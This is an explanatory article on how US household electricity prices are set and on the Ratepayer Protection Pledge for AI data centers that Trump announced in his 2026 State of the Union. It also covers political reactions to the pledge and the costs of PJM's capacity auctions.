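# Trump's State of the Union announcement of the Ratepayer Protection Pledge and the politics of electricity prices

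## How American electricity bills are set

In his State of the Union address on February 24, 2026, President Donald Trump said he had negotiated a "ratepayer protection pledge" under which large technology companies must provide the power for their own data centers, the buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence and other online services. A ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility's regulated charges for electricity, mostly households and businesses. Whether such a pledge can protect them depends on how the cost of a power plant or a new power line reaches a household's bill and on who decides the household's share, a decision that is mostly not the president's.

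### The parts of a bill

A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month is slightly above the 2023 average of 861 kWh, reported by Gorski, Brown and Aniti (2024) of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. The average residential price in 2024 was 16.48 cents per kWh, according to the EIA's *Electric Power Annual* (2025). At that price, the household would pay about $148 a month. Each one-cent increase in the price adds $9 to its monthly bill, or $108 a year, if its usage stays the same.

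The "average price" here is utilities' revenue divided by the kilowatt-hours they sell. The EIA calculates it this way and does not collect utilities' actual rates, according to its *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). The average therefore includes the fixed monthly charge that many utilities bill regardless of use. An actual bill lists that charge separately, and its rate per kilowatt-hour is correspondingly lower. A bill can also rise sharply while the price stays the same, because people use more air conditioning in a hot month.

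The money pays for power plants that generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines that carry it over long distances, and a local distribution network of poles, wires and transformers that brings it to the house. The American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by cities and towns, puts the average shares of cost at 58% for generation, 13% for transmission and 29% for distribution. On the $148 bill, that would be roughly $86, $19 and $43. Distribution probably makes up a larger share of a household's bill, since small customers cost more to reach than factories do. Bills also cover taxes and program charges, either as separate items or within the rates. Many states use these charges to fund environmental programs or help for poor customers.

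Wholesale power is only part of the generation cost. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts the average wholesale price for 2026 at $52 per megawatt-hour, or 5.2 cents per kWh, less than a third of what households pay. If that price fell by half and utilities passed on all the savings, the 900-kWh household would save about $23 a month. The rest of the generation charge covers costs such as keeping plants available for peak hours and, where the utility owns plants, paying off their construction.

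### Who sets each part

For most of the twentieth century, a single company generated and delivered the electricity in each territory. The state gave this utility a monopoly, and in return a utility commission, the state body that approves what a regulated utility may spend and charge, controlled its prices and profits. Federal laws of 1978 and 1992 then opened generation to competition, and many states split the business up. *Electricity* (2026), a primer from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the two arrangements that resulted.

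Under the older system, which still prevails in the Southeast and much of the West, the utility owns power plants as well as wires. In Georgia, for example, the state commission reviews the whole bill, including whether the utility should build a plant. Customers then pay for that plant over decades, even if building it turns out to have been a mistake.

In restructured states such as New Jersey, the local utility owns the wires and buys power from others. Generators bid into auctions run by a regional grid operator, and those auctions largely set the wholesale price. In some regions, a separate capacity auction also pays plants to be available at peak demand. Households can often choose a competing supplier. Those who stay with the utility usually get a default supply. The utility may have fixed its price at auction a year or more earlier, so a wholesale spike can take a long time to reach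 them. The state commission cannot simply order a cut in the power part of the bill, but it still controls delivery charges. These make up nearly 40% of the average bill, according to the EIA's *Retail electricity prices closely tracked inflation over the last 10 years* (2024).

The two arrangements overlap. Virginia's main utilities own power plants, yet the state belongs to PJM, the largest US grid operator, which covers all or part of 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C. *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026), a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, notes that owning plants partly shields a utility's customers from price spikes in PJM's capacity auction, because the utility can supply itself. The same spike can therefore affect the bills of two households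 on the same grid quite differently.

City-owned utilities and rural cooperatives mostly fall outside all this. Local governments or elected boards set their rates, and no shareholders take a profit.

### Rate cases and the allowed return

An investor-owned utility that wants to charge more files a rate case, a proceeding that resembles a trial. The company presents its costs, consumer advocates and large customers contest them, and the commission decides. The number at issue is the revenue requirement, the total the utility may collect in a year:

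Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

The rate base is the value of the plants, lines and equipment that customers have not yet paid off. The allowed return on it covers interest to lenders and a profit for shareholders. The commission sets the profit rate, known as the return on equity. This rate is roughly a ceiling, and a utility that overspends between rate cases earns less.

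Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on new lines that will last 40 years, and the commission allows an overall return of 7%. In the first year, customers owe $95 million before taxes, made up of $25 million in depreciation and $70 million in return. If the utility sells 20 billion kWh a year and spreads the cost evenly, the price rises by just under half a cent per kWh, and a household using 900 kWh a month pays a little over $4 more each month.

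Utilities earn a return on what they build, but they generally pass fuel costs through to customers without a profit, often by an automatic adjustment between rate cases. A utility therefore earns more by building than by buying fuel cheaply, and critics have long complained about this. In the 2026 campaign, some candidates proposed cutting utilities' returns. Reuters' *Power bills and data centers cast rare spotlight on utilities* (2026) reports that utility advocates responded that this would barely change household bills and could reduce investment in the grid over time. Both claims can be true, because a slightly lower return on equity saves a household little each month but immediately matters to investors who supply billions of dollars.

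State utility commissions approved 64% of the dollars that electric utilities requested between 2021 and 2025, according to Berkeley Lab figures reported by Utility Dive (2026). Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in a few, including Georgia and Arizona.

The process can also be slow. Some costs reach prices immediately, while utilities hold others in special accounts until a later rate case or spread them over decades (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*). The price in any one year therefore partly reflects decisions by earlier governors, commissions and presidents. This makes it a poor measure of how current officeholders are performing, though politicians of both parties use it that way.

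### How a commission divides the cost

Once the commission has set the total, it divides the costs among classes of customers, mainly residential, commercial and industrial. It bases each class's share on measures such as how much electricity the class uses and how much it draws when the grid is busiest. It then turns each share into rates.

Households pay the highest price for electricity. In 2023 they paid an average of 16.00 cents per kWh, compared with 12.59 for commercial customers and 8.04 for industrial ones, according to the EIA's *Table 2.4. Average Price of Electricity to Ultimate Customers*. Much of the gap has a physical cause. As the EIA's *Factors affecting electricity prices* notes, a factory can take power at high voltage and needs little of the local network. The gap widened from 2019 to 2024, as the residential price rose 27% and the commercial and industrial prices each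 rose 19%. Wiser and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that part of the divergence may come from states' wish to attract employers and from the strength of large customers' lobbying.

A data center strains these rules because it is so large. Suppose, in another hypothetical case, that a utility's customers pay $1 billion a year for transmission, and the commission divides the cost by share of peak demand. A new data center then accounts for 10% of the new peak. If serving it requires lines that cost $150 million a year, the total rises to $1.15 billion. The data center pays a tenth of that, $115 million, and everyone else pays $1.035 billion, which is $35 million more than before. This is called cost shifting, because other customers cover costs that the utility incurred to serve one. If the grid had spare capacity and the new lines cost only $50 million a year, the data center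 would pay $105 million and everyone else would save $55 million.

So the same rule can produce either result, and the argument over data centers and bills is largely about which result occurs where. The EIA says growing demand in general can lower rates by spreading costs over more sales, provided it does not require large new investment. A commission can also change the rule by using a large-load tariff, a separate set of rates and contract terms for very large users. The tariff can require a data center to pay for its own lines, or to keep paying for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less.

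### What a president can change

The Federal Power Act of 1935 gave the federal government authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, but limited it to matters that states do not regulate. State commissions kept sole authority over the rates that homes and businesses pay, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federalism and the Electricity Markets*. A president therefore cannot order a lower household rate, but can influence the costs behind it.

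The most direct federal influence on electricity bills comes from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission rates and the rules of most wholesale markets, including capacity auctions. The president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them, but Congress set it up in 1977 as an independent agency. Texas runs its own wholesale market outside FERC's rate authority, and FERC cannot make anyone build enough power plants, which is a matter for the states.

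Fuel policy affects electricity bills because natural gas supplies about 40% of US electricity. Wiser and colleagues estimate that high gas prices after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 added 2 cents or more per kWh in some states, or at least $18 a month for the 900-kWh household. Presidents can open federal land to drilling and speed up pipeline approvals, which tend to lower gas prices. They can at the same time encourage exports of liquefied gas, which tend to raise domestic prices. Federal permits and tax credits affect which plants developers build, usually with a delay of years.

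Emergency orders work fastest. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Department of Energy order plants to run temporarily during a war or an emergency. By one count, the government used the power 29 times before 2000, 22 of them connected with the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. The second Trump administration has used it to keep aging plants open. For example, an order of September 25, 2026, requires the owners of a unit at Craig Station in Colorado to keep it available until late December, according to the department's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026).

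The legal dispute centers on the Campbell plant in Michigan. State and federal regulators had already found that the grid did not need it, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026), by lawyers who filed a brief in the case, argues that the department is taking over long-term choices that the law leaves to states. An emergency order that keeps a plant open at a loss can raise rates even as it adds supply, and litigants are still fighting over whether the local utility's customers or the whole region should pay.

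### Prices from 2010 to 2024

The average residential price of electricity barely changed for a decade and then jumped, according to EIA figures. The right-hand column gives each price in 2024 dollars, adjusted using the Consumer Price Index, the standard US measure of inflation.

| Year | Cents per kWh | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11.5 | 16.6 |
| 2013 | 12.13 | 16.3 |
| 2016 | 12.55 | 16.4 |
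| 2019 | 13.01 | 16.0 |
| 2020 | 13.15 | 15.9 |
| 2021 | 13.66 | 15.8 |
| 2022 | 15.04 | 16.1 |
| 2023 | 16.00 | 16.5 |
| 2024 | 16.48 | 16.5 |

The 2010 figure comes from the EIA's *Table 8.10 Average Retail Prices of Electricity, 1960-2011*. The price rose by about one cent between 2013 and 2020, with slight falls in 2016 and 2018. In 2021 it rose at the fastest rate since 2008, according to the EIA's *During 2021, U.S. retail electricity prices rose at fastest rate since 2008* (2022), and in 2022 it rose a further 10%. By 2024 the 900-kWh household was paying about $25 a month more than in 2021.

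After inflation, the residential price was about the same in 2024 as in 2010, and about 4% above its 2021 low. Wiser and colleagues find that the average price across all sectors, including businesses, fell 8% in real terms between 2010 and 2024. The choice of series can therefore determine whether national prices appear to have risen or fallen.

Electricity prices and their trends also vary widely between states. At 2024 prices, 900 kWh cost about $104 in Idaho and $288 in California. Over the decade to 2023, real residential prices rose by more than 2% a year in California and most of New England, while in Utah and Nebraska they fell by about 2% a year.

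Many households had trouble paying their energy bills even though the real price of electricity was flat. Electricity spending was 0.98% of personal income in 2024, at or near the lowest share since records began in 1970, and fewer households were behind on their energy bills than in 2019. But 34% of households told the Census Bureau that they had cut back on necessities to pay an energy bill, up from 29% in 2021. Utilities reported 13.4 million residential disconnections for nonpayment in 2024, among 143 million customers, and some customers were disconnected more than once.

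## The announcement in the State of the Union address

By early February 2026 the White House was drafting a response to complaints that data centers were pushing up household electricity bills. *White House eyes data center agreements amid energy price spikes* (Cai, Plautz and Bikales, 2026) reported on February 10 that the White House wanted some of the world's largest technology companies to commit publicly to a compact on the expansion of AI data centers. Besides addressing prices, the draft was also meant to protect water supplies and the reliability of the grid. The compact would be voluntary, and Semafor's *White House reportedly seeks data center pact with tech companies* (2026) described it as an attempt to shape how AI infrastructure is built without direct regulation.

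By the afternoon of the speech, a White House official had confirmed that Trump would announce "rate payer protection pledges". In *Trump to announce data center energy deals during State of the Union*, Picon (2026) expected him to say that companies had agreed to pay more for electricity in the areas where they were building data centers. That evening, Trump talked about building power plants, which is different from paying a higher rate for power from the grid.

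### The passage and its setting

Trump spoke for 108 minutes, longer than any president before him had spoken to Congress, according to PBS (2026). The pledge took up about 190 words in the first half, among passages on household costs. Shortly before it, Trump accused Democrats of using the word "affordability" while knowing that they had caused the high prices. The official transcript, *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2026), records him calling their statements "a dirty, rotten lie". He then discussed health insurance and prescription drugs, introduced a woman who had bought a fertility drug at a discount, and moved on to electricity bills and then homeownership.

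Trump accepted that prices had been high, blamed Democrats and declared that his policies were bringing them down. This claim was narrower than the Washington Examiner's *Here are Trump's top promises from his 2026 State of the Union* (2026) suggested when it summarized his attack on Democrats as a dismissal of concerns about affordability. Data centers did not fit this account well because his administration was promoting them, so Trump presented higher bills as something many Americans feared "could" happen.

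Electricity prices had already risen 7.1% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to EIA figures reported in *Trump takes victory lap on energy as electricity prices soar* (Picon, 2026). In a survey of 1,108 people included in Patteson and Merino's *Daily on Energy* the day after the speech, 64% had noticed recent increases in their own bills, as had 61% of Republicans. Patteson and Merino found no other direct mention of rising electricity prices in the address.

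The White House's *Presidential Address Before a Joint Session of Congress* (2026), the written text that Trump sent to Congress, has a shorter version of the passage. It includes the negotiated pledge, the companies' obligation "to provide for their own power needs" and the promise about prices, but not the lines about building power plants or the old grid, which Trump probably added as he spoke. The additions changed the meaning by suggesting that Amazon and Google would run power stations themselves. Under the written wording, a company could also provide for its power needs by paying someone else to build a plant or by signing a contract with a utility.

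### What Trump claimed

Trump claimed to have already "negotiated" a pledge, and some kind of talks had certainly taken place. As he left the Capitol, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Politico that the administration had agreements with the "brand-name" AI companies, "all of them", according to Colman and Behr (2026), in *Why the tab for powering data centers will keep rising*. At a briefing the next morning, he said "all of the hyperscalers are on board", meaning companies that run very large data centers, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. But he also told Patteson and Merino's newsletter that every developer had "been in a dialogue with us", which is less than an agreement, and he gave no list of companies that had joined.

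One company, the AI developer Anthropic, publicly confirmed that night that it was joining the pledge and would cover all the electricity price increases its data centers caused for consumers, NOTUS reported. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the pledge "an important step" but seemed to stop short of committing to it, according to The National. Two days after the speech, Politico's *‘Maybe a handshake deal’* (2026) still could not establish whether the administration had finished negotiating.

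In his next sentence, Trump went from describing a deal to giving an instruction, saying "We're telling" the companies that they have an "obligation". He cited no law, regulation or contract, the usual sources of such an obligation. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Summons Amazon, Google, Meta to Sign Power-Cost Pledge* (2026) reported the next day that the promises would lack the force of law. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, said a president cannot give them that force by himself because data centers mostly get their power through contracts that state and federal regulators oversee. In WHYY's *Trump said data centers should build their own power source* (2026), Peskoe called the announcement an "unenforceable corporate commitment".

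Trump then said the companies "can build their own power plants as part of their factory". Many were already planning to. Cleanview, a data firm, had found 46 US data centers with plans for power plants at or beside them. The vast majority of these plants would run on natural gas, according to *Trump wants Big Tech to build its own power plants* (2026).

Trump predicted that "no one's prices will go up" and that in many communities they would fall "very substantially". A data center that supplies its own power does not compete for electricity from existing plants, which removes one cause of higher bills, but others remain. Colman and Behr listed power lines, fuel, land and gas turbines. The waiting list for turbines had reached five years, and their prices had more than doubled. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told them that buyers were in "a bit of a bidding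 war". Utilities need the same turbines and gas, and their customers pay for both.

The cost of power lines is another problem. Brandon Owens, founder of the advisory platform AIxEnergy, attributed most of the current pressure on costs to transmission, distribution and "system readiness", and noted that these costs remain even if a data center generates its own power. PJM had approved $11.8 billion in new transmission projects, with data centers as the largest recipients, and was spreading the cost over a region of 67 million people, or about $176 a person before any return to investors.

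Trump did not explain how prices would fall. A data center that runs entirely on its own plant pays nothing toward the existing wires, so it cannot lower other customers' rates by sharing that cost. Its neighbors would gain only if the plant sold spare power cheaply. Three days later in Texas, Trump said that companies would give "any excess" back to the grid. He did not estimate how much there would be, and a company that has waited years for turbines will presumably want to use most of the power they produce.

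The method was not new, despite Trump's boast of "a unique strategy never used in this country before". Besides the 46 projects, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had said in a recent budget address that he wanted data centers to generate their own power, and had promised faster permits to developers that met certain standards. Kliger (2026), in *What Trump Did and Didn’t Say About AI*, pointed out that PJM had proposed that large new users either bring their own generation or cut back when the grid is under stress. Several technology companies had also made promises about costs before the speech. One person familiar with the plan told Colman and Long (2026), in *War and uncertainty cloud Trump’s AI pledge rollout*, that officials were trying to take credit for "going with the tide". Trump may, however, have been the first president to ask the whole industry for such a commitment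 at once.

Trump justified all this by saying that the grid was old and "could never handle" the amount of electricity needed. Analysts do count the aging grid among the reasons for rising prices, but "never" was an exaggeration, and his own Energy Department was acting as if the grid could be expanded. The day after the speech, it announced a $26.5 billion loan package, the largest in its history, for two subsidiaries of Southern Company, a utility group. Patteson and Merino reported that the money would help build or upgrade more than 16 gigawatts of power and support over 1,300 miles of transmission and other grid projects. An official said that some of the projects related to hyperscalers' data centers, so the government was lending public money partly for the benefit of companies Trump had just told to look after themselves.

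Wright also told Politico on the night of the speech that, in addition to paying for generation, the companies would "advance some money to add additions to the grid". This detail mattered because it addressed costs that on-site generation leaves out. He did not say how much money the companies would advance or who would receive it. "Advance" could mean that they would give the money outright, or that they would lend it and get it back later through rates that everyone pays.

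Trump also said the arrangement would ensure that the companies themselves could get electricity, a claim that drew less notice. Getting power is a reason for a developer short of it to build a plant, regardless of what happens to other customers' bills.

### AI, China and energy in the rest of the speech

By Kliger's count, Trump mentioned AI only two more times, both in connection with First Lady Melania Trump. He cited her support for AI legislation and a national AI competition for students and teachers. He mentioned China once, according to the full transcript in Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump's State of the Union Address, 2026* (2026). In a story about the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, Trump said that "Russian and Chinese military technology" had protected Maduro's fortress.

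Trump made the case to households purely on price. He never told viewers that the United States was in a race to build AI, that it needed data centers to win, or that the pledge would help it get them. This was a striking omission for an administration that calls its goal "AI dominance", meaning that the United States should lead the world in AI.

Outside the chamber, Wright made the argument that the speech had left out. He told Politico that the president was keen for the country to lead in AI, but that "it's got to be a win for America", and not only for the Americans who use AI. Wright had been telling developers that they needed the public on their side. On a call with reporters about the Southern Company loan, he said that a much larger grid would let the country lead in AI and bring back manufacturing, and that prices could come down at the same time, according to Axios.

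Trump said more about energy than about AI, but he mostly discussed oil and gas. He cited record natural gas production, an extra 600,000 barrels of oil a day, 80 million barrels from Venezuela and gasoline below $2.30 a gallon in most states. The average price of gasoline was $2.94 on February 23, according to Picon, and Patteson and Merino found no state with an average below $2.30. Trump did not connect any of this with the pledge, though natural gas would fuel most of the planned on-site plants. Shortly before he turned to electricity bills, he said that people could not believe how far energy was "going down", and compared it to a tax cut. Gasoline had become cheaper, but electricity had not.

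### A deal, an order or a permission

The verbs in the passage variously describe a negotiated deal, an order and a permission. A company can refuse a deal, and if it accepts, it owes only what it agreed to. An order does not need the company's consent, but it does need legal authority. A permission does not require anyone to do anything. The difference matters to households because it determines whether anybody can object when a new data center draws power from the grid without bringing its own supply.

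News organizations interpreted the announcement differently. Reuters' *Tech Giants Required to Build AI Data Centers with Power Plants* (2026) reported that the companies "must build their own power plants", and *Trump wants Big Tech to build its own power plants* described a mandate. Politico took its headline from Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican state senator in Georgia, who thought it was "maybe a handshake deal".

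Trump named no company, released no text, set no deadline and described no means of enforcement. His only reference to timing was a promise of good things "over the next number of years", according to The New York Times' *Full Transcript of President Trump's State of the Union Address* (2026). He also did not say whether the pledge covered existing data centers, or whether a company could meet its obligation by buying the output of a plant that already served other people.

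The next day, White House spokeswoman Taylor Rogers told Politico that the companies would "build, bring, or buy" power for new AI data centers. This was much looser than what Trump had said, since only "build" requires the companies to construct anything, and "new" excludes existing data centers. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the March 4 text, uses the same three verbs. Officials also announced that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Oracle and OpenAI would sign it at the White House that day. Anthropic, the only company that had said outright on the night of the speech that it was joining, was not on the list.

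At a port in Corpus Christi, Texas, on February 27, however, Trump said of the companies: "I made it mandatory where they have to build their own electric power plant". According to the official transcript, *Remarks on Energy in Corpus Christi, Texas* (2026), he also said that cutting energy costs was among the most important ways to bring down consumer prices, because "everything follows energy". He was less enthusiastic about the data centers themselves. He recalled asking how the owners of these big plants made their money, being told "information", and deciding that he liked oil better.

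Six people familiar with the plan told Colman and Long that the federal government could not enforce it. They described it as an attempt to use the president's public platform to show companies and utility regulators what he wanted. The White House declined to say whether it intended to make the pledges binding. Another person, speaking anonymously to Politico, said that companies were bound only "by your unwillingness to make the president angry". That unwillingness may give the president real leverage over firms with much business before the government, but only while he stays interested. A household that thinks a data center has raised its bill cannot invoke that leverage before a utility commission.

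### The Democratic response

Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia, elected the previous November, gave the Democratic response from Williamsburg. Her state has the world's highest concentration of data centers, and the Washington Examiner judged that Trump's proposal "proactively rebutted" her speech. But Spanberger mentioned energy only twice, and she did not mention data centers or the pledge. She listed energy with housing, health care and child care among the costs that Virginians had told her were too high. She also said that the tax and spending law Republicans passed in 2025 was "driving up costs in energy and housing", without explaining how.

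Her most specific charge about the cost of living was that tariffs had cost American families more than $1,700 each. She also raised foreign competition, which Trump had left out, and accused him of ceding "economic power and technological strength" to China.

She may have kept her message general on purpose. PBS reported that Democrats planned to carry it across the country before the midterm elections, and tariffs and health care affect voters in places that have no data centers. A governor of Virginia also has reason to be careful about the data center industry. Ross Snare, who chairs the chamber of commerce in Prince William County, told The National that data center taxes had brought the county about $294 million in the previous year.

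Representative Summer Lee of Pennsylvania, who gave a separate response for the left-wing Working Families Party, attacked "AI moguls" for their growing wealth. She did not mention electricity bills either.

### Reactions up to March 3

The industry welcomed the pledge in terms that suggested companies would not have to change much. James Burnham, general counsel of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, said he was proud to take part and that xAI had never pushed up bills for the people living near it. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told WHYY that it was working with officials to ensure that data centers "continue to pay their own energy costs". If data centers already paid all their costs, as "continue" implies, the pledge could not save anyone money on their bill. Tyler Saltsman, who runs EdgeRunner AI, made a better case for the pledge to The Blaze. He said private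 money would pay for new plants, which could take pressure off the public grid and in some regions add to supply.

Republican state legislators welcomed the announcement but also wanted legislation. Kyle Hilbert, the speaker of Oklahoma's House, called it a step in the right direction while backing a state bill on the costs of data centers. Hufstetler wanted a law that would make the companies pay for their electricity, water and taxes "like everybody else does". He thought the president's support would help, because companies would hear the same demand from Washington and the states. But the day after the speech, a Georgia Senate panel advanced a revised version of his bill with fewer protections for consumers.

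Democrats mostly attacked the pledge's lack of a guarantee. Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it a "toothless, empty promise" based on backroom deals. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said a handshake with the technology companies was not good enough. Steve Padilla, a California state senator with two bills of his own on the subject, credited Trump with recognizing the problem, but he too wanted legal protections. Padilla and Hufstetler agreed with each other more than either agreed with the White House.

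Environmental groups objected both to the pledge and to the kind of power data centers would use. Climate Power's *FACT CHECK* argued that Americans support data centers that run on clean energy and oppose those that run on coal and gas. Food & Water Watch, which trusted neither the companies nor the administration, wanted to halt data center construction. Democratic senators Chuck Schumer and Sheldon Whitehouse had made a related point by inviting workers from offshore wind projects that the administration had tried to stop. Halting power plants already under construction is hard to reconcile with wanting more electricity quickly.

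Peskoe said the administration was putting the pledge "on the wrong entities". Utilities build the lines that serve data centers, and they could propose different rates to their regulators without waiting for the president or the technology companies. Some already had large-load tariffs that, according to Colman and Behr, charge for 80% to 85% of the planned power even if a project never materializes. Without such terms, Silverman said, a utility could spend $3 billion on the grid for a data center that never opens or uses less power than expected, leaving "Grandma" with the bill. A company's promise to build its own power plant does not address that risk unless it also covers the grid upgrades.

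People in the power business were cautious before Trump spoke. Lakin Garth of the Smart Electric Power Alliance, an industry group, had said at a recent event for utility regulators that it was "really challenging to eliminate all risk". Briana Kobor of Google said earlier in February that the company wanted to pay its fair share of the costs of serving it, but she warned against getting "too creative" with rules that could last for decades.

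The pledge also had to calm opposition that was only partly about electricity bills. *Local news coverage shows Trump's pledge...* (Berger, 2026), a review for the watchdog group Media Matters, collected reports of objections to data centers over water, noise and air pollution. On-site gas plants could worsen air pollution for the people living nearest, even if they kept everyone's bills down.

The American attack on Iran then overshadowed the rollout. Colman and Long reported that the war threatened to raise natural gas prices, because Europe would want more American gas to replace interrupted supplies from the Middle East. When they asked about the pledge, the White House referred them to Trump's comments of March 3, in which he predicted that oil prices would drop once the fighting ended, although almost no American electricity comes from oil.

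On the same day, Nick Elliot, a senior adviser on the White House's National Energy Dominance Council, gave a conference of power producers the clearest official account of the pledge so far. He said it was meant to address both affordability and the "insatiable demand" for energy to run AI. It would encourage companies to bring new power plants into service, rather than simply set up beside existing ones, either through utilities or through contracts with independent producers. Elliot said affordability was "the single biggest thing" the West Wing asked about.

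## The mid-Atlantic grid and the question of what raised bills

Data centers had been raising bills on the PJM grid since June 2025, including for households with no data center nearby, but Trump's address treated such increases as something people feared might happen. PJM buys most of the region's generating capacity in one auction, and the price that took effect that June was more than nine times the previous one. PJM's independent market monitor attributes over half of that auction's cost to data centers.

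### How the auction sets a price

Power plants earn most of their money by selling electricity, but some are needed for only a few peak hours a year and cannot cover their costs that way. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility commission, calls this the "missing money" problem. The capacity market fills the gap by paying plants to be available at peak demand, whether or not they run.

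Before each auction, PJM estimates the highest demand it will face in a year that runs from June to May, including demand from data centers that local utilities expect to connect. It then adds a reserve large enough that supply should fall short on only one day in ten years. For the year beginning in June 2028, it sought 156,013 megawatts (MW), according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

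PJM first reduces the capacity each plant can offer to account for the chance that it will fail when supply is tightest. Plant owners then offer that capacity at the lowest price they will accept. Large customers can also offer to cut their use on request, which counts as capacity.

PJM accepts offers from the cheapest upward until it has enough supply, then pays every accepted seller the same price. In practice, it uses a sloping demand curve, so the price rises as supply gets scarcer.

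Suppose a small grid needs 140 MW of capacity. Plants offer 100 MW at $30 per megawatt-day, 50 MW at $100 and 20 MW at $300. The grid needs part of the $100 block, so every plant it buys from gets $100 per megawatt-day, and customers pay $14,000 a day. A data center then adds 15 MW of demand, raising the total to 155 MW. The grid now has to buy some of the $300 block, so every plant gets $300. The data center pays $4,500 a day, the full price of all the capacity it uses. Everyone else pays $42,000 a day for the same 140 MW, three times as much as before.

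A data center can therefore pay its whole bill and still raise other people's bills, because its demand raises the price paid to existing power plants. The extra $28,000 a day goes to the owners of those plants. This problem differs from cost shifting, and dividing costs fairly does not fix it.

PJM charges the cost of capacity to the companies that sell electricity to customers, mainly utilities and competing suppliers, based on how much their customers use when the grid is busiest. Those companies recover the money through the supply part of the bill. An area has its own, higher price only when the power lines into it cannot bring in enough capacity from elsewhere. PJM found no such area in its last two auctions, so a household in rural Pennsylvania faced the same capacity price as one beside the data centers of northern Virginia.

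### What the auctions cost

| Year (June to May) | Result announced | Price per megawatt-day | Auction total | Monitor's estimate for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | February 2023 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | none |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
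| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

These prices are for the region in general, but customers around Baltimore and in much of Virginia paid more in the 2025/26 auction. The cap on the last three results came from an agreement between PJM and Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania. Without the cap, the 2026/27 auction would have cost $3.2 billion more, according to the monitor's figures in Utility Dive.

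The monitor, a firm called Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centers added to the cost of each auction by calculating what it would have cost if PJM had left them out of its forecast. S&P Global (2026) reports the estimate for 2025/26, and Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs* reports the latest one. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, put the total for the four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46% of the cost of capacity, in remarks summarized by BTW Media. Most of this is for data centers that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 was for data centers that were not yet finished.

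The falling percentages do not mean that data centers came to matter less, because once the price reaches the cap, further demand adds to the shortage instead of raising the price. PJM fell about 210 MW short of its target in the 2026/27 auction, according to Utility Dive, then 6,516 MW and 6,831 MW short in the next two. These shortages leave PJM with thinner reserves when the grid is under the most strain, though they do not make blackouts certain.

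Data centers were not the only reason the 2025/26 auction cost more. The monitor estimated that it would have cost about $5.4 billion without them, more than twice the previous year's total. Generating capacity inside PJM had fallen by about 12,600 MW since the 2021/22 auction, and PJM had changed how it discounts plants for unreliability. Some of the increase is an accounting change, because the territory of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, rejoined the auction that year and its costs were added to the total.

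The Trump administration blames power plant closures. The Department of Energy's *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) accuses the region of embracing an "energy subtraction agenda". State and federal environmental rules did encourage some of the closures. But the capacity price was also $50 or less in three auctions in a row before the jump, which gave owners of old coal plants little reason to keep them open.

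High prices are supposed to attract new plants, but the July 2026 auction drew 525 MW of new and expanded generation, less than a tenth of the shortfall and down from 774 MW in the previous auction. In mid-2025, more than 46,000 MW of projects that PJM had approved were still unbuilt, which PJM (2025) blamed on permits, supply chains and changing project economics. Lahvis and colleagues add that the auction guarantees a price for only one year. A developer has to recover the cost of a gas plant over decades, without knowing how many data centers will be built or what PJM's rules will be. So for now, most of the extra money goes to existing plants.

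### From the auction to a household's bill

Take a household that uses 3 kilowatts, or 0.003 MW, when the grid is at its peak. Its monthly capacity charge is its peak use times the price times 30 days:

- 2024/25: 0.003 × $28.92 × 30 = $2.60
- 2025/26: 0.003 × $269.92 × 30 = $24.29
- 2028/29: 0.003 × $325.00 × 30 = $29.25

The increase between the first two years is almost $22 a month. PJM's formula also adds the household's share of the reserve and subtracts the discount for unreliable plants. In the latest auction these two adjustments nearly cancel out, and the charge for 2028/29 would be about $27.50.

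Many bills rose by less because utilities that own power plants can supply themselves, and others had already bought capacity under private contracts. PJM (2026) therefore warned, when it announced the July result, that the $16.4 billion was not the total cost to customers. The new price also reaches bills in stages where a utility buys its default supply under contracts that end at different times.

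Bills also rose later than the auction price. Households began paying the July 2024 price in June 2025 and will begin paying the July 2026 price in June 2028. When Trump announced the pledge in February 2026, PJM had already set its main capacity prices through May 2028, so technology companies' promises could do little about that part of the bill before the next presidential campaign was well under way.

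New Jersey had little protection because its utilities no longer own power plants. Average bills there rose by roughly 17% to 20% in 2025. An 18% increase would add about $22 to a $120 bill. Lahvis and colleagues attribute the rise partly to the capacity auction.

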